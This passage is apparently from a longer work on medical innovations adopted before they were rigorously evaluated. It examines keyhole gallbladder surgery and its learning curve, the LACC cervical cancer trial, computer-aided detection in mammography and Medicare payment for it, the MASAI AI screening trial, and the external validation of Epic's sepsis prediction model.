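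No such trial preceded the keyhole gallbladder operation. An assessment panel of the American Medical Association found virtually no literature on its complication rates, according to *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, and 35 of the 40 panellists stressed that surgeons should practise on animals and then operate under an expert's supervision. By the time the National Institutes of Health panel called the operation safe and effective for most patients with painful gallstones, about 80% of patients were already having it. The panel also reported that no well-controlled studies existed and that none were likely, largely because patients would not give up the most advanced treatment to join a trial.

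### Bile duct injuries and the learning curve

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon closes and cuts the cystic duct, a short branch that connects the gallbladder to the common bile duct. The common bile duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine, and cutting it by mistake is one of the worst errors in this operation. The patient usually needs more surgery, and the duct may narrow months or years later. This mistake is easier to make in keyhole surgery because the surgeon sees a flat image from an unfamiliar angle and can't feel the tissue by hand.

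The Southern Surgeons Club followed 1,518 patients in academic and private hospitals for the first large study, *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991). It reported seven injuries to the main bile ducts, a rate of 0.5%. The rate was 2.2% among the first 13 patients of each surgical group and 0.1% among later patients. Surgeons call this improvement with practice the learning curve.

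Later work on the club's members looked at individual surgeons rather than groups. *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* covers 55 surgeons who performed 8,839 operations and caused 15 bile duct injuries. Gibbs and Auerbach report in *Learning Curves for New Procedures* that a statistical model predicted 90% of the injuries would occur within a surgeon's first 30 operations. In a Belgian survey they cite, the injury rate fell from 1.3% in a surgeon's first 50 cases to 0.35% afterwards, but some surgeons who had done more than 100 operations still injured bile ducts.

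A national survey, *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), collected 77,604 cases from 1,750 heads of surgery departments and found an injury rate of 0.6%. The true rate was probably higher, because fewer than half of the 4,292 hospitals answered and departments with bad results had little reason to report them. The National Institutes of Health panel noticed that several major centres with low injury rates were receiving more patients who had been injured in surgery elsewhere.

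Deziel (1995), in *Laparoscopic General Surgery*, put the early injury rate at about 0.5%, two to five times the usual rate for the old operation. If surgeons had used the keyhole method for 80% of the 600,000 operations in 1991, that rate would have meant 2,400 injuries that year, compared with roughly 500 to 1,200 if the same patients had had the old operation.

Better training could probably have prevented some of this. In a Japanese study that Gibbs and Auerbach describe, eight surgeons performed ten keyhole operations under supervision as part of their training, while another eight had only two observed training sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. The study was small, and the surgeons reported their own complications, but supervising ten operations is a modest precaution. Patients could not easily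 protect themselves, because few could judge a surgeon's competence or would have known how many of these operations the surgeon had done.

In 1992, New York State's health department sent every hospital in the state a memorandum asking for closer attention to surgeons' training, supervision and results. Seven unusual and severe complications had alarmed officials, and when they tabulated all the incidents hospitals had reported, they found injuries to the large blood vessels of the abdomen and a rise in major bile duct injuries. In the memorandum, they also reminded hospital boards that the boards were responsible for deciding who could perform the operation, and that its risks should not exceed those of the open procedure.

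Bernard and Hartman (1993), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, estimated from the New York reports that serious injuries might be about 15 times as common after keyhole surgery as after open surgery. Their estimate is far above Deziel's figure for bile duct injuries, though it also covers other serious injuries. Incident reports are also a poor basis for estimating a rate, as the TruDi case shows. But the department did not need a precise rate to ask hospitals whether their surgeons had learned the operation.

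The Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons also published training standards and guidelines on which surgeons hospitals should allow to operate. Anwar and Pappas present these as a response to the memorandum, but Deziel, writing for one of the society's committees, says surgeons were the first to recognise the need. Gibbs and Auerbach note that such guidelines were based more on common sense and experience than on rigorous evidence, and that nobody knew how much they influenced hospitals. Surgeons now learn the operation during residency and typically perform it more than 50 times before they graduate.

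### Safer operations, but more of them

Despite the bile duct injuries, deaths per operation fell. Steiner and colleagues examined discharge records from all 54 acute care hospitals in Maryland for *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994). The share of patients who died in hospital after gallbladder removal fell by a third, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992. But the yearly rate of operations rose by 28%, from 1.69 per 1,000 residents in 1987–1989 to 2.17 in 1992, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly.

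Together, the two changes would reduce deaths by about 14% in a population of constant size, so there may have been a small improvement that the study could not distinguish from chance. Keyhole patients were also younger and less often had an acutely inflamed gallbladder. Their lower death rate therefore overstates the method's benefit, even though the researchers adjusted for such differences.

Deziel suggested that patients and their family doctors had become willing to accept surgery for milder symptoms. The National Institutes of Health panel had warned that the new method should not widen the grounds for removing a gallbladder. Most people with gallstones never have symptoms, and they gain little from an operation. But treatment relieves typical gallstone pain in nearly 90% of cases, and some people with this pain may previously have put up with it because they dreaded the large incision.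 The Maryland figures do not show how many of the extra patients belonged to each group.

Researchers eventually ran randomised trials, though patients' preferences interfered. In Montreal, the McGill Gallstone Treatment Group assigned 38 patients to keyhole surgery and 32 to open surgery through a much smaller cut than usual. All but one of the keyhole patients had their assigned operation, but only 25 of the small-incision patients did. The median hospital stay was three days for the keyhole group and four for the small-incision group, according to *Randomised controlled trial of laparoscopic versus mini cholecystectomy* (1992). The results appeared two months after the National Institutes of Health panel met.

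In *Randomised, prospective, single-blind comparison of laparoscopic versus small-incision cholecystectomy*, Majeed, Troy and colleagues (1996) guarded more carefully against bias. Staff who expect keyhole patients to recover quickly may send them home sooner for that reason alone. The researchers therefore randomised 200 patients in the operating theatre and put identical dressings on all of them, so that staff caring for them did not know which operation they had had. Four experienced surgeons performed both kinds of operation.

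The keyhole operation took a median of 65 minutes, against 40 for the other operation. Both groups spent a median of three nights in hospital and took three weeks to return to full activity. Employed patients went back to work after five weeks in the keyhole group and four in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Terpstra (1996), in *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, pointed out that in each of three earlier trials, patients recovered three to eight days faster after keyhole surgery. But by the mid-2000s researchers had compared the two operations in 13 trials with more than 2,300 patients, and the combined results showed no significant difference in complications or recovery.

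So the main benefit may have come from making a smaller cut, which surgeons could have done without a camera, new instruments or a steep learning curve. These trials do not show that patients were wrong to prefer keyhole surgery to the old large-incision operation, which was clearly harder to recover from. Few surgeons offered the small-incision version.

Surgeons now use the keyhole method for most gallbladder removals, and Anwar and Pappas credit it with changing care after other operations too. Before keyhole surgery, surgeons taught that the length of a cut did not affect healing, and they routinely kept patients from eating for days after abdominal surgery. When keyhole patients recovered quickly, surgeons began to feed other patients earlier and send them home sooner. Surgeons later tried removing the gallbladder through a single cut or through a natural opening such as the mouth, but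 neither technique showed a clear advantage or became common.

### Cervical cancer and the LACC trial

Surgeons went on to use keyhole methods for many other operations, including some for cancer. They often treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, part of the vagina and the surrounding tissue. Some surgeons did this operation with ordinary keyhole instruments, and others used a robot, whose arms hold the instruments while the surgeon controls them from a console.

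Early observational studies found less blood loss, shorter hospital stays and fewer complications than after open surgery, with no loss of survival. Based on such studies, American and European guidelines accepted keyhole and robotic hysterectomy as options, according to *Surgical Treatment for Early Cervical Cancer in the HPV Era*. *Results of a German wide survey towards current surgical approach* reports that keyhole surgery had become the standard choice in Germany and elsewhere in Europe by early 2018.

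Blood loss and hospital stay are known within days, but a cancer may take years to return. Early cervical cancer also has a good outlook, so a study needs many patients and long follow-up to detect a difference in survival. If surgeons chose keyhole surgery for women with smaller tumours, this could also have hidden a disadvantage.

The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial, which ran at 33 centres around the world from June 2008, was designed to show that keyhole or robotic surgery was no worse than open surgery, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*. In June 2017, after 631 of a planned 740 women had enrolled, the trial's safety committee stopped it because more women were dying in one of the two groups.

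After three years, 93.8% of the women assigned to keyhole or robotic surgery were alive, compared with 99.0% of those assigned to open surgery, a difference of about five deaths for every 100 women. After four and a half years, the cancer had returned or the patient had died in 14% of the keyhole group and 3.5% of the open group. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* gives the risk of death as six times as high after keyhole surgery, with a range from 1.8 to 20 times. The range is wide because few women died in either group, but even its lower end is a serious increase. Complications and quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups, so the women in the keyhole group did not get the easier recovery that had made the surgery attractive.

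In 2018, the year the LACC results appeared, Alexander Melamed and colleagues published an analysis of American cancer records that also found worse survival after keyhole surgery. The study was observational, so differences between the women who had each operation could have accounted for the worse survival. But it covered ordinary hospitals too, which made it harder to attribute the trial's result to the particular centres that took part. In 2019, after surgeons had been using robotic devices to treat cancer for years, the FDA warned patients and doctors that nobody had established that the devices were safe and effective for this purpose.

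Some surgeons objected that those operating in the trial had too little practice at keyhole surgery. The 33 centres each enrolled an average of about two women a year, half of whom had keyhole surgery. Many centres presumably also treated women outside the trial, so the surgeons' experience cannot be judged from these numbers. The objection would also be stronger if guidelines had restricted the operation to experts. If it is safe only when the most skilled surgeons perform it, other surgeons' patients still need to know what results their own surgeons get.

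Surgeons who used robots had a better argument, because only 50 of the 319 women in the keyhole group had robotic surgery, too few to judge it separately. This leaves open whether robotic surgery is as safe as open surgery, but it is no reason to assume so.

*Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer*, a February 2026 review, credits LACC with changing how surgeons treat the disease. Surgeons who gave up keyhole hysterectomy could return to an open operation they already knew, and they had evidence that more of their patients would live if they did. Obstetricians, who kept using the fetal monitor after its trials, could point to fewer seizures and had to worry about lawsuits if they stopped.

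### The IDEAL framework

In 2009 a group of surgeons and researchers published a plan for testing new operations in stages, called IDEAL after its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* describes the early stages. A surgeon first tries the operation on a handful of patients to see whether it is possible. In the development stage, surgeons treat a small, selected group and record each change to the technique until it is stable. During exploration, several hospitals pool their results, agree on which patients should have the operation, and find out whether a randomised trial is feasible. The main trial takes place in the assessment stage, followed by surveillance for late or rare harm.

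Thomas Chalmers wanted doctors to randomise their first patients, whereas the IDEAL framework lets surgeons refine the technique and gain some practice before the main trial. This suits operations with a steep learning curve. A trial of each surgeon's first 13 gallbladder patients would have made the keyhole method look much more dangerous than it later was. But enthusiasm for an operation can grow during the delay, and the framework works only if surgeons keep the operation within a study until the trial is done. The keyhole gallbladder operation became standard in only about four years.

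The framework is a set of recommendations, and surgeons have been slow to follow it. *Surgeon views regarding the adoption of a novel surgical innovation*, a 2024 systematic review, cites research showing that surgeons often apply the framework incorrectly or not at all, and that a surgical unit faces no barrier to adopting an untested technique.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers struggle to define and identify innovative procedures, as Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024) note in *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*. Surgeons make small changes all the time, and few would stop for a trial whenever they tried a different clamp. Keyhole gallbladder removal changed how surgeons entered the abdomen and what they could see and feel, which is why experienced surgeons were injuring bile ducts again. Yet even this operation could pass for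 a modification, because what surgeons did inside the abdomen was the same as before.

Surgeons are again changing how they remove gallbladders. At some American centres, they use robots in up to a quarter of these operations, according to Anwar and Pappas. Researchers still disagree about whether robotic surgery is as safe as ordinary keyhole surgery and worth its cost.

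## Computer-aided detection in mammography: paid for first, tested later

Unlike a new operation, software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) needs the FDA's permission before a company can sell it. In screening, radiologists check the mammograms of women who have no symptoms, and only about five in 1,000 turn out to have breast cancer within a year. Small tumours are easy to miss among so many normal images. Computer-aided detection (CAD), the first diagnostic software widely used in breast screening, marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again.

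### What the FDA approved in 1998

The first product was the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. A scanner digitized the X-ray films, and the software searched them for masses and for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. The radiologist first read the films without help, then looked at the software's marks on a screen and decided whether to re-examine any of the marked areas. The system cost $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

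FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the agency approved ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, six months after receiving the application. R2 chose premarket approval, the stricter route, partly because it hoped that the FDA would then require the same of its competitors and that those with less money would give up.

The evidence came mainly from old films. When a woman is diagnosed with breast cancer, radiologists can often see the tumour on an earlier mammogram that a colleague passed as normal. Researchers collected such films and ran the software on them. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) set out to measure how many of these missed cancers CAD could identify and whether it made radiologists recall more women for further tests. R2 said radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that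 ImageChecker detected up to 85% of those. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, the improvement was from roughly 80 cancers found in every 100 to almost 88.

Tests on old films could show whether the software marked a cancer, but not whether a busy radiologist would act on the mark. CAD typically put two to four marks on a mammogram, nearly all of them on normal tissue. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues calculated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic claim, it would find about one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. The tests also could not show whether finding these cancers sooner helped women live longer.

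Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging in 1998 that computer-aided detection was “measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist”. He wondered whether radiologists would spend so much money on it.

### How Congress came to pay for CAD

In 2001, three years after the approval, American radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, paid at most $69.23 for a screening mammogram that year, and until April it paid nothing extra for using the software.

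In the autumn of 2000, Congress considered bills to raise Medicare's payments for new breast-imaging technology. The debate was mostly about digital mammography, which records images electronically instead of on film. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* reports that the head of Fischer Imaging, which was developing a digital machine, named his company and GE Medical Systems as supporters. GE would not discuss its lobbying. It also had a financial interest in CAD, as the main investor in R2's $11 million funding round in 1998, and had agreed to supply ImageChecker with its digital machines. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a breast cancer charity, also backed higher payments.

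The American College of Radiology opposed the proposal, although its members stood to earn more from it. In a letter to Congress, it objected to tying payment to a technology that independent researchers had not shown to be better, and warned that “corporate interests, rather than scientific study” would seem to decide what was medically appropriate. The college did care about money, and wanted Congress to consider payments for screening mammography in general the following year. But it asked for evidence before payment, as McKinlay recommended.

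Congress went ahead at the end of 2000, passing a law that added $15 per mammogram for technology that converts a film to a digital image and then uses software “to identify possible problem areas” (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*). In the memorandum *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), HCFA, the agency that ran Medicare, told its contractors to start paying on 1 April 2001. The added payments for about 12,000 mammograms would cover ImageChecker's list price, but not its running costs.

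By 2003 the fee had risen to $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Only $3.31 was for the radiologist's work, and the rest went to whoever supplied the equipment.

Use of CAD then grew quickly. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) finds from Medicare claims that clinics used CAD for about 39% of screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008. In Health Imaging's *AIM*, Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, says CAD use “skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage in 2000”.

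Payment was probably the main cause, but not the only one. Around the time Congress acted, the radiologist Timothy Freer presented a study of 12,860 women at a clinic in Texas, in which CAD helped find 20% more cancers without an undue rise in recalls (AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* covered his talk). At the usual rate of about four cancers found per 1,000 women, the clinic would have found roughly 50 in all, so the increase amounted to about eight. Digital mammography also made CAD more convenient, because staff no longer had to scan films. Some radiologists may also have hoped that CAD would protect them from lawsuits over missed cancers.

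The Medicare claims are a rough check on the importance of money. Doctors in private practice are more likely than hospital doctors to own their equipment, and so to receive the larger part of the fee. In 2008 private offices used CAD for 81% of screening mammograms and hospitals for 70%. The difference fits the financial explanation, but it is small, and many hospital radiologists evidently wanted CAD too.

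### Three large studies, 2007 to 2015

Fenton led a large study of CAD in ordinary clinics, published in 2007. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that it covered 43 facilities in three states and more than 222,000 women, who had about 429,000 mammograms between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare results at those facilities before and after they adopted it.

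At those seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists recalled three more of every 100 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 4.20 afterwards. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to tell whether the rise was real.

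Fenton's study had other weaknesses. All seven facilities used an early version of ImageChecker on film mammograms, and their radiologists were new to it. Leaving out the first three months of use at each facility made little difference to the results, but some radiologists may need longer than that to learn which marks to ignore.

The next year, a British randomised trial called CADET II gave a more favourable result. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that European guidelines call for two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. This finds more small cancers but takes twice as many readings. CADET II tested whether CAD could replace one of the two readers.

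*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a study of 31,057 women at three English centres, comparing reading by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist using CAD. For 28 out of every 30 women, staff read the same images both ways. Those women had 227 cancers, of which two radiologists found 199 and one radiologist with CAD found 198. CAD led to slightly more recalls, 3.9% of women against 3.4%, or about five more in every 1,000.

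Lehman and colleagues then did a much larger study of American clinics, which dealt with several weaknesses of the earlier work. They looked at 625,625 mammograms, all digital, that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience did not explain them. Unlike Fenton, Lehman's team found no increase in false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of CAD's marks.

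Radiologists did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, when they used CAD. They found 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it. CAD is good at spotting the calcium deposits that often accompany these cells. Doctors disagree about how much finding the extra cases helps, because some would never become dangerous.

The most worrying result concerned 107 radiologists who used CAD for some mammograms but not others. They caught 89.6% of cancers without the software but only 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, since this was a subgroup and the radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. But they also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible tumour abnormal if CAD had not marked it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence,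 or to miss what the machine does not flag. The FDA had approved ImageChecker for use after a complete first reading, which should guard against this bias, but only if radiologists read just as carefully when they know they will look again.

By then Medicare paid about $7 for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman's team put the total cost at over $400 million a year.

### Why the British and American results can both be right

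The British trial compared CAD with a second radiologist, while the American studies compared it with a radiologist working alone. If CAD does as well as a second radiologist, a British clinic can free that radiologist for other work. An American clinic has no second radiologist to replace, so CAD has to find more cancers to be worth its cost.

This does not fully resolve the conflict. If two radiologists find more cancers than one, and one radiologist with CAD does as well as two, then CAD ought to help a radiologist who works alone. The British researchers suggested this, but their trial did not test it, because it did not include a comparison with a single radiologist working without CAD.

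Differences in how radiologists work may account for the rest. In Lehman's study, radiologists recalled about 9% of women, compared with less than 4% in the British trial. A radiologist who recalls 9% of women has probably already noticed most of the suspicious spots that CAD would mark, and so has less to gain from it. Radiologists in a trial may also consider the marks more carefully than radiologists in a busy clinic do. Neither explanation has been directly proven, but both are reasons for an American clinic not to rely on the British result.

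Other research supported the American studies' findings. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of ten studies, which found that CAD significantly increased recalls but not the number of cancers detected. In a later experiment with digital mammograms, CAD neither improved nor worsened radiologists' readings.

### Payment and use after the studies

Fenton argued in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, adapted from a commentary on Lehman's study, that Medicare should stop paying for CAD. In 2017, Medicare ended the separate fee and included the software in the price of a mammogram, so clinics now receive the same amount whether or not they use CAD.

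Until then, the studies had little visible effect. John Keen and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 of the country's roughly 8,500 mammography facilities, according to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). Among facilities with digital equipment, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, according to Radiology Business. These are shares of facilities, not mammograms, so they can't be compared directly with the Medicare figures. Keen's team had expected a decline. They suggested that radiologists valued CAD for finding calcium deposits, and that some did not know about the American studies or did not accept them.

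Clinics also had little reason to stop using CAD. They had already paid for the equipment, insurers were still covering its use, and radiologists who ignored its marks lost only a little time. Clinics could have given it up easily but would have lost income, whereas hospitals kept the fetal monitor partly because they would have had to hire and retrain nurses to do without it.

### MASAI: a randomised trial of deep learning

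Newer programs use deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from examples, in this case many thousands of mammograms. Older CAD relied more on features that engineers had chosen. The newer programs can also score a whole mammogram for the likelihood of cancer, and a clinic can use the scores to decide which images need the most attention.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this approach in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. The program, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

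The researchers checked early on that AI was not causing radiologists to miss cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it. The table gives the results for the whole trial. The number of cancers found comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next screening is due or within two years of a woman's last one.

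| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The smaller workload alone would matter to a screening programme that is short of radiologists.

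The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading, meaning that it would lead to less than a 20% increase in interval cancers, and it did show this. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which reproduces a press release, nevertheless presents the 12% as an established benefit.

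It is also unclear how much the additional cancers mattered. AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would have been unnecessary. The higher sensitivity does not show that the extra cancers mattered, because detecting a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity.

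The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers in the AI group (38 compared with 48), though they did not treat this as a formal test. Both observations are encouraging, but comparing the two groups at their next screening would be more informative. If AI had mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

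MASAI measured the accuracy of screening and did not test whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only one version of one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but it would change which mammograms got a second reader, and MASAI did not test the effect of that change.

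### Clinics that adopted AI before the results

By early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The article's headline misstates the trial's result for interval cancers. Clinics had already been using such programs for years. The FDA made them easier to sell in February 2020, when it moved software like ImageChecker out of its highest risk class. New programs of this kind can now generally reach the market through 510(k) clearance.

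In Germany, screening centres put an AI reader into routine use while MASAI was still under way, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the results. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which cancer detection rose by 17% and 18%. These increases are closer to MASAI's result than Freer's early success with CAD was to Lehman's result, so the clinics that moved early may well have been right about detection, but they could not yet have known whether interval cancers would rise.

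Some American clinics sold AI directly to patients. By early 2024, the imaging chain RadNet was charging women $40 for an AI reading of their mammogram, a fee insurance generally did not cover. The MASAI trial's early safety results were out by then, but its results on interval cancers were still two years away. Even those results would not have shown whether the AI reading helped these women, because the trial compared AI with reading by two radiologists, and most American women have only one radiologist read their mammogram.

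## The Epic sepsis model: a prediction tool supplied with the hospital's own records system

Hospitals could start predicting sepsis with much less effort than mammography clinics needed to adopt CAD, because Epic supplied both the hospitals' electronic records and the prediction model. The clinics had to buy CAD as a separate product, and most waited until Medicare paid extra for it.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. “We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis,” the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

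### What the model computed and why hospitals switched it on

Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018. The company had developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a form of logistic regression, which gives each item of information a weight and adds the results into a single score. It used what staff had already entered in the record, including the patient's age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Every 15 or 20 minutes it produced a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

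By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model. Epic's records software was in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, so many could add the model without installing another company's product or connecting it to their data. Academic researchers had designed many other sepsis models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Hospitals were also under pressure to act on sepsis, because federal agencies judged them on it and a Medicare quality measure called SEP-1 encouraged early treatment.

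Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw the use of machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system. The health system had a licence for the model, but no independent researchers had validated it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh and his colleagues decided to test it on Michigan's patients.

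### Two correct alerts in eighteen

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert and ignored scores recorded after sepsis began. The model's AUC was 0.63.

The model gave an alert for 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of all who had it. For every 100 patients, about 7 would have sepsis and 18 would set off an alert. Only about 2 of those 18 would have sepsis, so staff would check 16 patients who did not, and the model would miss 4 or 5 who did. Picking 18 patients at random would find about one case, so the model did only slightly better than chance.

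Those figures count each patient once, however often the alert goes off. If doctors evaluated the patient at every high score, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours. Staff who get so many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had it, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also set the onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare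 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration, without the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said that customers had “complete transparency” into the model. Jercich quotes the company's statement in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

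The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen a score of 6 for its real alerts, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and it would not have changed the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Local tuning could not have helped much, because the weights in this version were fixed.

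Epic had a better argument about the patients and the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the original model have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, the highest of which matches Epic's best figure. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan may therefore have been an unusually hard test. But a hospital could not know which result to expect without running its own test of the model.

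Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped some of them, but the hospital would have had about 38 alerts for each of the 183. The model failed to flag another 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about 40% of them, or roughly 680, did not get timely antibiotics either. It therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late.

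Epic said its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked it to lower mortality. Fewer deaths would matter far more than a poor AUC, but there is little evidence that the model reduced them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. But it only compared patients before and after the introduction, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who look harder for sepsis tend to find milder cases, which alone can lower the death rate among patients with the diagnosis.

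### Scores that followed the doctors

A sepsis alert is useful only if it flags patients whose doctors do not already suspect sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, and that order goes into the patient's record. Epic's original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because the doctor had already acted on her suspicion.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the model's accuracy changed when they excluded later scores, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62, close to the 2021 result, when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they included only scores from before clinicians had ordered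 any of the relevant tests or treatments. With only those scores, the model flagged one in five sepsis cases, and 5% of its alerts were correct.

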